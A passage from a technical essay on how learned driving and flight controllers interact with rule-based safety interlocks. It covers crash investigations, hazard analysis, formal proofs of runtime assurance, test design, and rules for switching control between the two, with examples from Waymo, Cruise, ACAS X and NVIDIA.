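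The same ambiguity affects reports about Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* concludes that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In one case, a car stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. An overcautious planner could have caused the stop, or an interlock could have overridden a planner that would have kept going. These faults need different repairs, since retraining the planner would not help if a separate rule applied the brakes.

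To establish that an interlock interfered with a recovery, investigators need at least three facts: what the driving software had planned, which rule changed or blocked that plan, and what the actuators then did. The NTSB had all three for the Tempe crash. Cruise's filing describes the rule and its effect, but the corrective action had ended before the rule moved the car, so the two were not trying to control the brakes at the same time. For the Zoox and Waymo braking events and Cruise's unexpected braking, there is no public evidence of what the software had planned or which rule, if any, changed or blocked the plan.

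According to BGR, stability control and anti-lock brakes still work to prevent skidding and keep the car under control after the driving software has sent a braking command. They may therefore act during any hard automated stop, including a successful one, so their activity in a crash would not by itself show that they caused harm. Investigators would have to calculate what the car would have done without them, as Volvo did with its emergency braking.

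### What incident records leave out

Crash reports can omit even basic facts. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, had to judge from the reports whether each driverless-car crash was serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* says that they based this on the type of impact, the damage and the injuries, and counted only 22 per cent of 736 crashes as serious enough. If a report doesn't state how severe a crash was, it is unlikely to record whether the learned controller or the safety interlock controlled the brakes for half a second.

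The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, according to Axios. This makes it unlikely that conflicts between Waymo's driving software and its protection systems often injure people. However, the rate combines all causes, so the crashes that the same software prevents could mask a small number of harmful interventions. Axios also reports that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims because companies report inconsistently.

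Companies usually hold the detailed data themselves. Koopman's (2024) safety analysis of the Cruise crash relied mainly on two reports commissioned by Cruise, a redacted technical report by Exponent and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The two reports are still the best public evidence about the crash, and deliberate flattery is less likely because their findings were damaging to Cruise.

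Where a report begins and ends can also change what a crash appears to show. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise initially told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had then dragged her. Smith notes that the company's later 30-day report to NHTSA did mention the pull-over and the dragging. From the first account alone, the regulators would have known only that the car braked in an emergency and stopped, and would have had no reason to examine the rule that moved it again.

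## Hazard analysis, verification and testing of the combined system

Cruise's pull-over rule caused harm because the software had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. Engineers who reviewed the rule and the classifier separately could have approved both. Engineers have to examine the parts together, on paper, by mathematical proof or by testing, to find such a conflict before a machine operates.

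### A hazard analysis of the network and its protections

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a diagram of what controls what, because components that work as designed can still interact to cause an accident. In many other hazard analyses, analysts start from a list of components and consider how each could break. For STPA, they draw every controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. They then consider how each command could be dangerous: the controller might send it in the wrong situation, fail to send it when needed, send it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Analysts call each of these an unsafe control action. They work out what could lead to it and write requirements to prevent it.

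Hobbs and colleagues carried out the first STPA of a neural network under RTA, using a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. The network would fly an aircraft, either the X-62A or a Learjet, into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A safety filter would correct its commands to keep the two aircraft apart and inside the test range. The aircraft's own safety trips would stay active, and a safety pilot could take over at any time.

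In one unsafe control action, the filter could start to avoid the lead aircraft with a manoeuvre that exceeds a trip's limit, and the trip would then cut off the filter halfway through. The derived requirement is that the filter must "provide geofence and collision avoidance within the EPM limits", where the EPM, or envelope protection monitor, is the part that trips. Sensor noise can also cause a trip when the aircraft is only close to a limit, so the network and the filter must both stay inside the limits under noise. Hobbs and colleagues left open how much margin this takes. A wide margin would prevent needless trips but leave the filter less room to manoeuvre.

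Another unsafe control action is to switch the filter off and then on again when the aircraft are already too close. The filter would start outside its safe set, where the CBF is negative and has to rise at once. If the CBF is the distance beyond the minimum separation and α is 0.5 per second, a filter that starts 40 metres inside the minimum requires the aircraft to move apart at 20 m/s immediately, which may be impossible or take a violent manoeuvre. The study's requirement is that the interface "will alert the pilot/test engineer before they turn the RTA back on", but it doesn't specify what the filter should do if they go ahead.

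The analysis also revealed missing feedback. Hobbs and colleagues added several signals to their diagram, including a record of when the filter was active. The public accounts of the X-62A's flights lack such a record. Their list includes no signal from the filter to the network, so the network would have to infer the filter's corrections from the aircraft's motion. The humanoid experiments suggest that information from the filter can help a great deal.

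STPA can also miss conflicts between the requirements it produces, because analysts usually go through the commands one at a time. In this study, one requirement is that the filter should reuse the network's last command if the network stops sending any, and another is that a faulty network should output a default value. During a turn away from the lead aircraft, the last command would continue the turn, while a default of level flight would end it. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as work in progress, so a later version may resolve this conflict. A finished list would still give no estimate of how often each unsafe control action occurs.

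### A proof that treats the network as a black box

NASA researchers have proved a safety result for the simplex architecture that holds whatever commands the untrusted controller issues. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, checked it with PVS, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. Write S for "the machine is safe", M for the monitor's condition for leaving the learned controller in charge, and G for a condition under which the backup can take over. Designers have to show that

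- S holds at the start, and so does M or G;
- from any safe state, the machine stays safe while the learned controller runs between checks, and G holds whenever M fails;
- from any state where G holds, the backup keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

S then holds at all times. Proving the second condition for an unknown network requires only limits on what the machine can do, such as a top speed. The proof then assumes the worst commands within those limits.

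The monitor checks M at least every τ seconds, so the worst case includes everything the network could do just after a check. In one of the examples, a drone and an oncoming aircraft approach each other along the same line. The backup accelerates the drone sideways at A until it is D metres off the line, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. If both aircraft can fly at up to V, the monitor has to switch once the gap is no more than

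D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

With D at 10 metres, A at 5 m/s² and V at 15 m/s, the sideways move takes 2 seconds. The switching distance is 73 metres if the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and 100 metres if it checks every second. A slower monitor therefore has to intervene earlier, when the network may still have time to recover by itself. The proof also requires τ to be less than √(2D/A), which is 2 seconds here.

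In another example, one drone follows another and the backup brakes at A. Here τ must not exceed the time needed to brake from the highest permitted speed to the lowest. The researchers discovered this limit only when they tried to complete the proof. The printed switching distance gets shorter as τ gets longer. This cannot be right, because the following drone may keep closing in between checks. The error may be only in the paper, but engineers who copied the formula into their software would lose the guarantee.

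The head-on example also assumes that the drone has no sideways motion until the backup takes over, but the network may already be dodging. Suppose the network starts to dodge left at 5 m/s² one second before the switch, and the backup always dodges right. At the switch, the drone is 2.5 metres to the left and moving left at 5 m/s, and the backup takes one second to cancel that speed. With checks every 0.1 seconds, the switch may come at a gap of 70 metres. The aircraft then pass each other 2.3 seconds later, when the drone has swung back to within about 60 centimetres of the other aircraft's line. Without the switch, the drone would have been almost 28 metres clear. Designers could add sideways speed to the model, but they would then need a longer switching distance or a backup that can choose its direction.

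Slagel and colleagues add a second monitored condition for the handback, which keeps the backup in control until M holds again. The safety proof covers any number of handbacks. A separate rule establishes that some run of the backup returns the machine to M, but not that every run does. In their third example, a fixed-wing aircraft has to stay within a circular airspace, and the network regains control when the monitor detects that the aircraft is back in the inner part. If the network always steered outwards, the backup would keep turning the aircraft round forever, and the safety proof would still hold.

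### Proving what a network does over time

The simplex proof shows that the backup can rescue the machine from a bad network. To prove that the network itself avoids danger, engineers have to analyse its outputs. Much of the early work on this concerned ACAS X, a family of systems that detect other aircraft and advise pilots how to avoid them. ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table of scores, which researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce in far less memory.

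The first checks of these networks covered single decisions, such as whether the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that such checks do not guarantee safety over time, because each piece of advice changes the situation for the next. They built two simplified systems, one advising climbs and descents and one advising turns, and analysed each network together with the aircraft's motion.

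For the vertical system, the researchers divided the possible encounters into 653,600 cells. A verification program found all the advice that the network could give in each cell. The researchers then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated the process from those cells. The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so it may report a near collision (within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) that could not happen. If it reports none, this proves that none can occur.

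The vertical network passed, even when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. When the pilot could also respond up to three seconds late, near collisions became reachable. For example, the network may advise a descent when the intruder is just above, while the pilot is still following earlier advice to climb. Once the aircraft has climbed past the intruder, the network may reverse its advice, and the late pilot is again doing the opposite of the current advice. A fixed rule that blocked a second reversal removed the near collisions.

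Sensor errors caused a similar problem in the horizontal system. With position errors of up to 5 per cent, the network might advise either a strong left or a strong right turn in many cells, so it could keep reversing until the aircraft met. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising or blocking repeated reversals here too, but do not report a proof with that change.

When an interlock overrides a network, the aircraft carries out something other than the network's current command, much as it does when a pilot responds late. A three-second delay was enough to invalidate the proof for the vertical system, so a network proved safe by itself may need a new proof if an interlock can override it for that long. The rule against second reversals would also need a new proof, because an interlock may command something the network never advised.

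### Why separate proofs may not combine

A proof that the network is safe without the interlock may no longer apply once the interlock is added. A proof that the interlock is safe with any network still applies if its assumptions hold, but it may not cover all the hazards that the network's proof covered. The two proofs may also rest on different assumptions about timing, sensors and how control returns to the network.

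*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) criticises an earlier proof for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, because the proof examined only separate instants. In the paper's example, two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second. Head-on, they close by 1,300 feet in a second, more than the 1,000-foot width of the collision zone, so the intruder could pass through the zone between checks made one second apart. The paper's method bounds the motion over the whole interval between checks.

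Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis also advances in one-second steps, but the objection barely weakens their basic horizontal result. Their aircraft fly at 200 and 185 feet per second and stay at least 1,046 feet apart at every step. They could come at most about 193 feet closer between steps, so they would remain well outside the 500-foot limit.

The models also differ in when a command takes effect. Clavière and colleagues assume a delay of one second after the measurement the command is based on, to leave time for the calculation, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's basic model applies the command immediately. If engineers verify the network under one assumption and the interlock under the other, at least one of the proofs does not describe the real machine.

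If a network and an interlock use separate sensors, the safety proof for each may allow for errors in its own sensors but not for disagreement between the two sets. At a range of 10,000 feet, an error of 5 per cent is 500 feet, so the network and the interlock could place the same intruder on opposite sides of the aircraft's path and command opposite turns.

Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for the network also starts only from encounters in which the intruder is far away or has just come within sensor range. After an override, the network takes over in the middle of an encounter, perhaps in a state that the proof doesn't cover. They also calculated how late the horizontal network could begin to act. It was provably safe if the aircraft could first fly straight for 24 seconds without any risk of the intruder coming within 2,000 feet. With 20 seconds, near collisions were reachable. They had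 in mind an aircraft busy avoiding a second intruder, but designers could use the same calculation to set the release condition for an interlock.

Such calculations are practical only for small networks. Each horizontal network had three inputs and five layers of 25 units, and analyzing the whole set took 227 hours of processor time for one pair of aircraft speeds. Allowing for sensor errors made the analysis about a hundred times slower. Engineers have to rely mainly on testing for a network that steers from camera images.

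### How many activations a test needs

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews how engineers tested ACAS X in simulated encounters. They drew the encounters from a statistical model of air traffic that researchers had built from nine months of radar tracks over the United States. If the probability of a near collision is one in a billion, estimating it reliably takes billions of simulated encounters.

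Interlocks have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose an interlock fires in 1 of every 1,000 random runs. Ten thousand runs then contain only about ten activations, and the other 9,990 runs provide no evidence about how the interlock and the controller work together. If n independent activations pass without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

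| Failure-free activations | Upper bound per activation | Random runs required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
| 60 | 5% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 million |

A report of "10,000 runs without a crash" can therefore be accurate and say almost nothing about the interlock.

Engineers can get 3,000 activations with less computation by starting the tests where the interlock is about to act. They can save the simulator's state just before each of the ten activations and restart from it 300 times, with small changes in speed, friction or sensor noise. These runs are not 3,000 independent activations, because they all start from the same ten situations. If the machine fails in one kind of situation that accounts for a fifth of all activations, ten random activations will miss it about 11 per cent of the time, and more restarts will not reveal it. Engineers can also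 construct starting states by hand, but the controller might never reach some of them.

Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. If an encounter comes up 100 times as often as in reality, each result from it gets a hundredth of the usual weight. The estimate remains unbiased, but Katz and colleagues warn that deciding which encounters to make more common is difficult. The cross-entropy method can help by adjusting this choice over several rounds of simulation.

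### Searching for failures and injecting faults

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures instead of estimating how common they are. Engineers train a second learning system to control the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles. This system earns reward for causing a failure, and more if the disturbances were likely, so it learns to find the most probable ways for the machine to fail. Katz and colleagues report that aircraft collision avoidance was one of the method's first uses, and that researchers have since applied it to automated driving and flight management systems.

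The ordinary search may return mostly crashes that no interlock could have prevented. To find conflicts, engineers can run each scenario twice, with the interlock on and off, and reward the search only for crashes that happen with the interlock on but not with it off. This can reveal conflicts that nobody thought of, but only those caused by disturbances the search controls. If it finds none, the machine may be safe or the search may have been too weak.

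In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce a fault and observe the result, as NASA did when it simulated hardovers on the F-15. For an interlock, the timing of the fault can matter more than its size. The Qantas computers failed only when a second false spike came just as a 1.2-second timer ran out, so a test with one spike, or with two spikes 3 seconds apart, would not have revealed the flaw. Engineers should therefore repeat faults at intervals close to the length of every timer in the interlock's logic.

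Tests should also include a controller that opposes the interlock. TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, bases its advice on the assumption that the pilot will follow it after five seconds. In the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, the pilots of one aircraft instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advice. Katz and colleagues attribute the accident partly to the system's poor handling of behaviour outside its assumptions. A network trained without the interlock is also likely to behave in ways the interlock's design does not assume.

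### A test matrix

The table applies these ideas to a car whose learned controller swerves around an obstacle while emergency braking acts as the interlock. "Late" means later than the designers intended.

| Trigger | Before the swerve | During the swerve | After the swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The car brakes, and the controller then has to swerve at a lower speed | The car brakes when the steering is at its sharpest | The car brakes for a second obstacle while straightening up |
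| False | The car brakes for a phantom just before the real obstacle appears | A phantom ahead triggers braking in mid-swerve | A phantom triggers braking while the car is still sliding |
| Late | Old speed data delays the braking until just before the swerve | The delayed braking begins in mid-swerve | The braking begins when the car has already passed the obstacle |
| Missing | The controller has to avoid the obstacle without any braking | The brakes release halfway through the swerve | The brakes do not react to the second obstacle |

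Engineers should test each of the nine cases that have a correct, false or late trigger with one activation and with several in quick succession. Adding the three missing-trigger cases makes 21 combinations. Bounding the failure rate of each combination at 0.1 per cent takes 63,000 suitable runs in total, which is realistic in simulation. Ten trials of each combination on a real car would take 210 runs and would bound each failure rate only at 26 per cent.

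Every test run should continue after the interlock hands control back to the learned controller, until the car is driving steadily again. The interlock should release control at various speeds, headings and steering angles, including combinations that were rare in the controller's training. Even aviation offers little experience with automatic handback. Pilots return an airliner to its route by hand after avoiding a collision. Katz and colleagues describe an automatic return, which uncrewed aircraft may need, as a subject of continuing work.

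Like crash investigators, engineers need a record of what the controller commanded, what the interlock commanded and what the actuators did, here for every time step. From these and the car's motion, they can calculate

- the smallest distance to any obstacle or limit;
- the hardest braking and the sharpest change in braking, which can injure people without a collision;
- how long the tyres or actuators were at their limits;
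- how often control changed hands;
- how long the car took to settle after the handback.

Engineers should also repeat each simulated run from the same state with the interlock off. Suppose that in 3,000 pairs of runs the interlock prevents 200 crashes and causes 12. The total falls by 188, so comparing only crash rates would hide the 12 crashes the interlock caused. Engineers are looking for the conflicts in those 12 runs, which crashed only with the interlock on, and can replay each one to find which command caused the crash.

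### Real computers and real flights

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the machine's actual computers, and sometimes its actuators, to a simulation that runs in real time. It can reveal calculations that overrun their time slot, which a simulation on an office computer can miss because it can pause while the interlock calculates. One of the unsafe control actions in the Have Leash study is a filter sending its command late because of such an overrun.

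The longest delay matters more than the average. In the head-on example, the proof allowed 0.1 seconds between checks. If the computer took 0.5 seconds once during the emergency, the aircraft would close by a further 12 metres before the backup took over. Engineers should therefore measure delays during activations, when the filter may have to satisfy several constraints at once.

The Have Leash plan includes flight tests in which the aircraft carrying the network is real but the lead aircraft exists only in a simulator, which sends the lead's position to the real aircraft. These flights would test the network and the filter in a close encounter with real aerodynamics, without risking a collision between the two aircraft. The plan also includes flights in which a scripted controller replaces the network, so that engineers can trigger the filter at chosen moments. A fault that appears only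 with the network would suggest a problem in how the network and the filter interact.

Test flights with two real aircraft are few and cautious. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns. They chose encounters in which the aircraft would stay safely apart, so the flights could not test the most dangerous cases. The flights were mainly useful for checking and correcting the simulator, but they also exposed several performance problems. A later nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations led to further changes to the alerts and the tracking software.

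## Design rules and standards for combining the two

When a test reveals a conflict, engineers can change the interlock, the controller or the connection between them. Each change has drawbacks, and some interfere with others. The designers of the F-16's ground collision system dealt with this by ranking their aims explicitly.

### Why preventing collisions came third

In Auto GCAS, preventing collisions is the third priority, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues concede that this order may seem odd, but write that it proved critical to the system's acceptance.

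In practice, the two higher aims often determine when the system must do nothing. It must not start a recovery during a landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when the angle of attack is too high. A pilot close to a stall has to lower the nose, and an automatic pull-up would raise it, so the last condition keeps the interlock from interrupting the pilot's own recovery. While the system is inhibited, the aircraft has no automatic protection against hitting the ground. The pilot can also interrupt a manoeuvre or switch the system off.

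One argument for not interfering is that pilots might turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a pull-up with no collision imminent, would probably be enough to make pilots do so. This argument does not apply when a network is flying, because a network does not get frustrated by false fly-ups.

A needless intervention still has physical consequences, which vary from machine to machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which should almost never miss a person standing between them, even if they often reopen for nothing. Needless stops are similarly tolerable in a warehouse robot, but needless braking by a car on a motorway is dangerous. The aim of doing no harm applies equally when a network is flying an aircraft, because pulling up in a stall is just as dangerous as it is with a human pilot.

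### Late and hard, or early and gentle

An interlock that acts only at the last moment rarely interferes, but when it acts it needs nearly all of the machine's capability. Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a stationary obstacle on the idealised road where the tyres supply 8 m/s² in total. An interlock that brakes at the full 8 m/s² can wait until the obstacle is 25 metres away, but it then leaves no grip for steering. One that brakes at 4 m/s² has to start at 50 metres, but it leaves 6.9 m/s² for steering, enough for a swerve that needs 6 m/s².

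The gentle interlock is therefore compatible with the swerve. However, it acts 2.5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, when a competent controller may have good reason to wait before braking, so the interlock would slow the car on many ordinary approaches.

Designers can make a late intervention less abrupt by blending the two commands, giving the backup more weight as the machine nears the boundary. Like averaging, this works when both commands are to brake, but not when they are to swerve in opposite directions. Designers can also give the interlock more manoeuvres to choose from. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which is related to Auto GCAS but protects against other aircraft, chooses from nine. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a popular approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then use it. This lets the controller operate for longer,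 but engineers have to verify every manoeuvre, and the interlock still acts at the last possible moment.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing interlocks by how many time steps they spend in control and how much they change the command. Interlocks that intervene late tend to spend fewer steps in control, while those that intervene early tend to change the command less, so a manufacturer can make either design look good by publishing only the figure that favors it. For road vehicles, a two-stage response seems a sensible compromise. Uber's system, for example, could have braked lightly during its one-second delay.

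### One place where commands meet

Every actuator needs a single component that receives all the commands for it and applies a written priority rule. Without one, the latest command may win by accident, or engineers may have to disable one system, as Uber did before it agreed on priorities with Volvo. A fault in this component can block both the controller and the interlock, so engineers have to keep it simple enough to verify. That is difficult if the right priority depends on what the other actuators are doing.

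The priority rule also has to cover people. Auto GCAS ranks the pilot above the interlock, since the pilot can interrupt a recovery. Letting a learned controller do the same would defeat much of the interlock's purpose. On a machine with all three, a reasonable starting point is to rank the person first, the interlock second and the learned controller third. But the air accidents suggest that a startled person can also override a correct intervention. Support for explicit priority rules comes mostly from models and crash investigations, and less from experiments that compare rules on real machines.

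### Whether the controller should know about the interlock

A controller that receives the applied command and the size of the correction can distinguish an override from a slippery road and stop pushing against a limit it cannot change. CoFiT's results on the humanoid support informing the controller, since both trackers spent less time violating constraints when they received information about them.

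The argument against giving a network the interlock's exact limits is that it may learn to rely on the interlock to stop it. The controller and the interlock would then no longer be separate safeguards, and without the interlock, the controller would not have learned to stay away from those limits.

Informing the controller does not weaken the interlock's guarantee, provided that information flows only from the interlock to the controller, because the guarantee does not depend on what the controller knows. The risk is that the controller will be less safe when it operates without the interlock, and the reward used in training seems to affect that safety more than the information does.

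In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues trained networks to control a simulated pendulum from its state alone, with no signal from an interlock. In one group, whenever the network proposed an unsafe command, one from which the backup might not be able to recover, training substituted the backup's command and continued. In the other group, the unsafe command was added to the training data with a large penalty, and the backup ended the run safely. They then ran each network 1,000 times, stopping a run at the first unsafe command. With either of two training algorithms, networks from the first group failed every run, after about 15 of 500 steps on average, while networks from the second group completed every run.

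This result helps to explain the similar pendulum failure in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments. The substitution may have done damage there because PPO learns correctly only from commands that the network chose. But deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), one of the algorithms here, can learn from other commands and failed too. The more likely cause is that these networks never learned how bad their own unsafe commands were. The two groups also differed in whether a run continued after an unsafe command, so the penalty may not explain the whole effect.

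Sending the controller a signal about what the interlock is doing introduces one new fault. If the signal sticks at "interlock braking at 6 m/s²", the controller may leave the braking to an interlock that is not braking. Engineers therefore need to test the controller with the signal frozen and with it missing. On balance, it seems better to inform the controller, as long as the reward penalizes it when the interlock has to correct it and engineers also test it with the interlock switched off.

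### Correcting memory and choosing when to hand back

The same signal can correct a controller's memory, as it does in anti-windup. Engineers could keep a recurrent network running during the override and feed it the applied commands so that its memory stays current. Unlike a reset, this would preserve what the network has learned about the load or the road, but it would probably work only if training included such overrides. Strong evidence supports these corrections for conventional controllers, but there is little for recurrent networks.

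Early simplex designs disabled the untrusted controller until somebody re-enabled it, so they needed no rule for returning control automatically. Phan and colleagues propose two such rules. Under the first, the system simulates the network for several steps from the current state and returns control only if the monitor would not have to intervene again in that time. Under the second, it waits until the machine is some distance from the switching boundary. The paper's general formula for the second rule uses the farthest point on the boundary, which must be a mistake for the nearest, but the version for the simulated rover is sound.

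The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 metres to stop. With a safety distance of 0.2 metres and 1 centimetre for what its sensors might miss, a rover at top speed must switch to the backup if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. The network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres, which the rover covers in five time steps at top speed, prevents control from switching straight back.

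A distance rule is easy to verify, but it doesn't check whether the network can cope with the machine's speed and heading. This hardly matters for the rover, whose backup stops it, turns it to a safe heading and drives slowly away, but it could matter a great deal for a car released in the middle of a swerve. Simulating the network would test this, but, as with gatekeeper, that is hard for a network that steers from camera images.

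### Retraining while the backup drives

The Neural Simplex Architecture also retrains the network while the backup is in control, to reduce the chance that the same problem will trigger the backup again. During this time the network runs in "shadow mode", producing commands that don't reach the actuators. A simulator predicts the state each command would have led to one step later, and any command that would have triggered the backup receives a large penalty. The training algorithm updates the network with these results, and the updated network takes over at the handback.

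Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 starting points among 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of these runs and stayed in control for 70,974 steps, an average of about 16 seconds per run. They then tested copies of the network, without the backup, on the same 1,000 starting points.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
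| Would have triggered the backup | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than continuing the original training for another 3 million steps, probably because they concentrated on the places where the network got into trouble. But the obstacles stayed in the same positions throughout, so part of the improvement may come from the network learning that one obstacle field.

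The researchers also tested an artificial pancreas, a controller that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. It cannot take back an excessive dose, so its backup can only stop the pump. They deliberately under-trained the first network, and all 1,000 of its test runs reached a state in which stopping the pump might come too late, but none did after retraining. Both experiments were simulations in which the network received the machine's full state.

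If a network is retrained during operation, it regains control in a version that engineers have not tested. The simplex safety proof still holds, because it covers any network. But earlier results on how the network and the interlock behave together apply to the old weights, and in a fleet, every machine would gradually acquire a different network. Manufacturers could instead collect the shadow-mode data, retrain one network centrally and test it before release. The correction would no longer be immediate, but every machine would receive a tested network.

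### Learning when to switch

According to Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, fixed rules can switch to the backup controller too late or too early. A rule that waits until it predicts a collision may switch when no backup can prevent it. A rule that switches whenever the backup could not recover from the next state is safe, but it may interrupt a controller that would have avoided the danger itself. For example, it may stop a car from swerving past an obstacle when the car cannot brake in time.

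Miller and colleagues therefore train a neural network to choose which controller is in charge at each step. It can earn a point for every step in which the untrusted controller drives, and it receives a penalty for entering an unsafe state. The penalty is

r / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where r is the largest reward for one step, n is the maximum number of steps and γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. With the paper's γ of 0.995 and runs of 400 steps, it comes to nearly 1,500 points, more than the network could gain by accepting a collision. If a safe way of switching exists, the best-scoring one is then safe.

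The table compares the learned switch with a rule that calculates all the states the untrusted controller could reach. In most tasks, this rule switches if any of those states is unsafe. In the cruise control task, it switches earlier, if any of them would leave the backup unable to keep the vehicle safe. The figures are the share of time the untrusted controller was in charge.

| Simulated task | Prediction rule | Learned switch |
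|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another vehicle | 12% | 54% |
| Following a vehicle in two dimensions | 36% | 53% |
| The same with an obstacle | 78% | 53% |
| Following an aircraft past obstacles | 65% | 89% |
| Four vehicles following a leader | 54% | 47% |

The learned switch was also faster, taking about 6 milliseconds per decision with four followers, compared with 876 for the prediction rule. It violated no safety limit in 100 randomised runs of each task, which bounds its failure rate at about 3 per cent per run. The mathematical result guarantees safety only for the best possible switch, which ordinary training may not find. The untrusted controllers in these tests were conventional formulas, so the results don't show how the switch would work with a learned controller.

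The main objection to letting a large network decide when to intervene is that engineers would have to verify that network, which the interlock was meant to avoid. People trust an interlock because its rules are few, fixed and open to inspection. Such a switch would also fall outside the definition of an interlock as human-written logic.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, accept this objection and rule out deep networks for the switch, which decides when a drone should cut its engines and open a parachute. The switch computes a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as the drone's velocity, the wind, and the direction and distance to the edge of the permitted area, using learned weights. Engineers can inspect the weights and freeze them, which makes the switch a fixed rule. In their experiments, it consistently did better than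 a hand-designed rule.

The switch was awkward to train because the parachute cannot be repacked in flight. If training chose a random action in 1 per cent of steps, and half of those actions opened the parachute, a flight of 1,000 steps would have a 99 per cent chance of ending early, so training would include very few completed missions.

Designers could also keep a fixed rule as the final safeguard and let a learned switch intervene only before that rule applies, so that the safety guarantee would not depend on the learned part. But this gives up the gain that Miller and colleagues were looking for, which comes from letting the controller continue in states where the backup would fail. In those states, safety depends on the untrusted controller, however the switch is designed.

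### Separate sensors and repeated tests

Separate sensors for the controller and the interlock protect against shared faults, but they require extra hardware and can give the two systems conflicting measurements. Engineers can reduce these conflicts by sending the interlock's measurements to the controller as an additional input, while the interlock uses only its own. They also need a rule for large differences between the two sets of measurements, because neither set alone is enough to determine which is wrong.

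Engineers can change the controller without repeating the interlock's safety proof, but if they change the interlock, they have to test the controller again. Suppose the emergency braking in the swerving car triggers at a time to collision of 1.4 seconds instead of 1.0. The obstacle appears at 1.2 seconds, so the brakes now act before the swerve begins instead of during it. Tests with the old threshold would not have covered this sequence. Miller and colleagues likewise point out that a shield, an interlock that is active during training, has to stay in place in operation.

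A change to the interlock's thresholds, timers or priorities should therefore trigger new tests of the combined system, and retraining if the results get worse. The evidence for requiring retraining after every change is weak. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed their drone's filter after training, the drone flew more smoothly. Compulsory retraining would also make small safety fixes slow and expensive, which might discourage manufacturers from making them.

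### Cars with a learned driver and a rule-based one

Some of these choices are already reaching ordinary cars. In NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end network does the core driving, turning sensor data directly into a planned path. A "classical" safety stack, a second set of driving software built largely on explicit rules, runs in parallel. The system is level 2, so a person must supervise it and remains responsible.

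NVIDIA's executives have described two ways the rule-based stack can override the learned one. The first is a veto on a single action. In an example from an interview by Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post with Ali Kani, the company's head of automotive, the network finds a gap and plans a right turn at a red light where such turns are illegal, and the rule-based stack blocks it. The second is closer to a simplex switch. TechInformed (2026) quotes the chief executive, Jensen Huang, on a "policy and safety evaluator" that returns to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low.

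NVIDIA says the rule-based layer of its Halos safety software also includes automatic emergency braking. A car with all these functions could reject a planned path, switch to another driver or apply the brakes. The person can also adjust the steering without switching the system off. The arbitration has to cover every combination of these actions.

A trigger based on low confidence, unlike one based on closeness to danger, can switch controllers while the road is still clear, which would avoid many conflicts. But hard swerves are rare in ordinary driving data, so a network may be least confident just after it has begun one, and the evaluator might then switch controllers mid-manoeuvre. Huang's description does not specify how the evaluator measures confidence, whether it can switch during a swerve, or when the network regains control.

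It is also unclear how independent the two stacks are. NVIDIA claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Se says the current car has cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and centralised computing, but does not mention lidar. If both stacks run on the same computer, a fault in it could stop both, and the driver would have to take over.

A driverless car has no such fallback. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes a planned robotaxi model that also runs learned and classical stacks in parallel. According to Se, its hardware design has two main computers, 14 cameras, nine radars and a lidar, so that the car can continue if one part fails.

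Se noticed occasional hesitation and slight "ghost braking" (braking for no visible reason), but a passenger cannot tell which stack caused it. The rest of this account comes from company statements, which describe the intended design but give no data on how often one stack overrides the other or what happens next.

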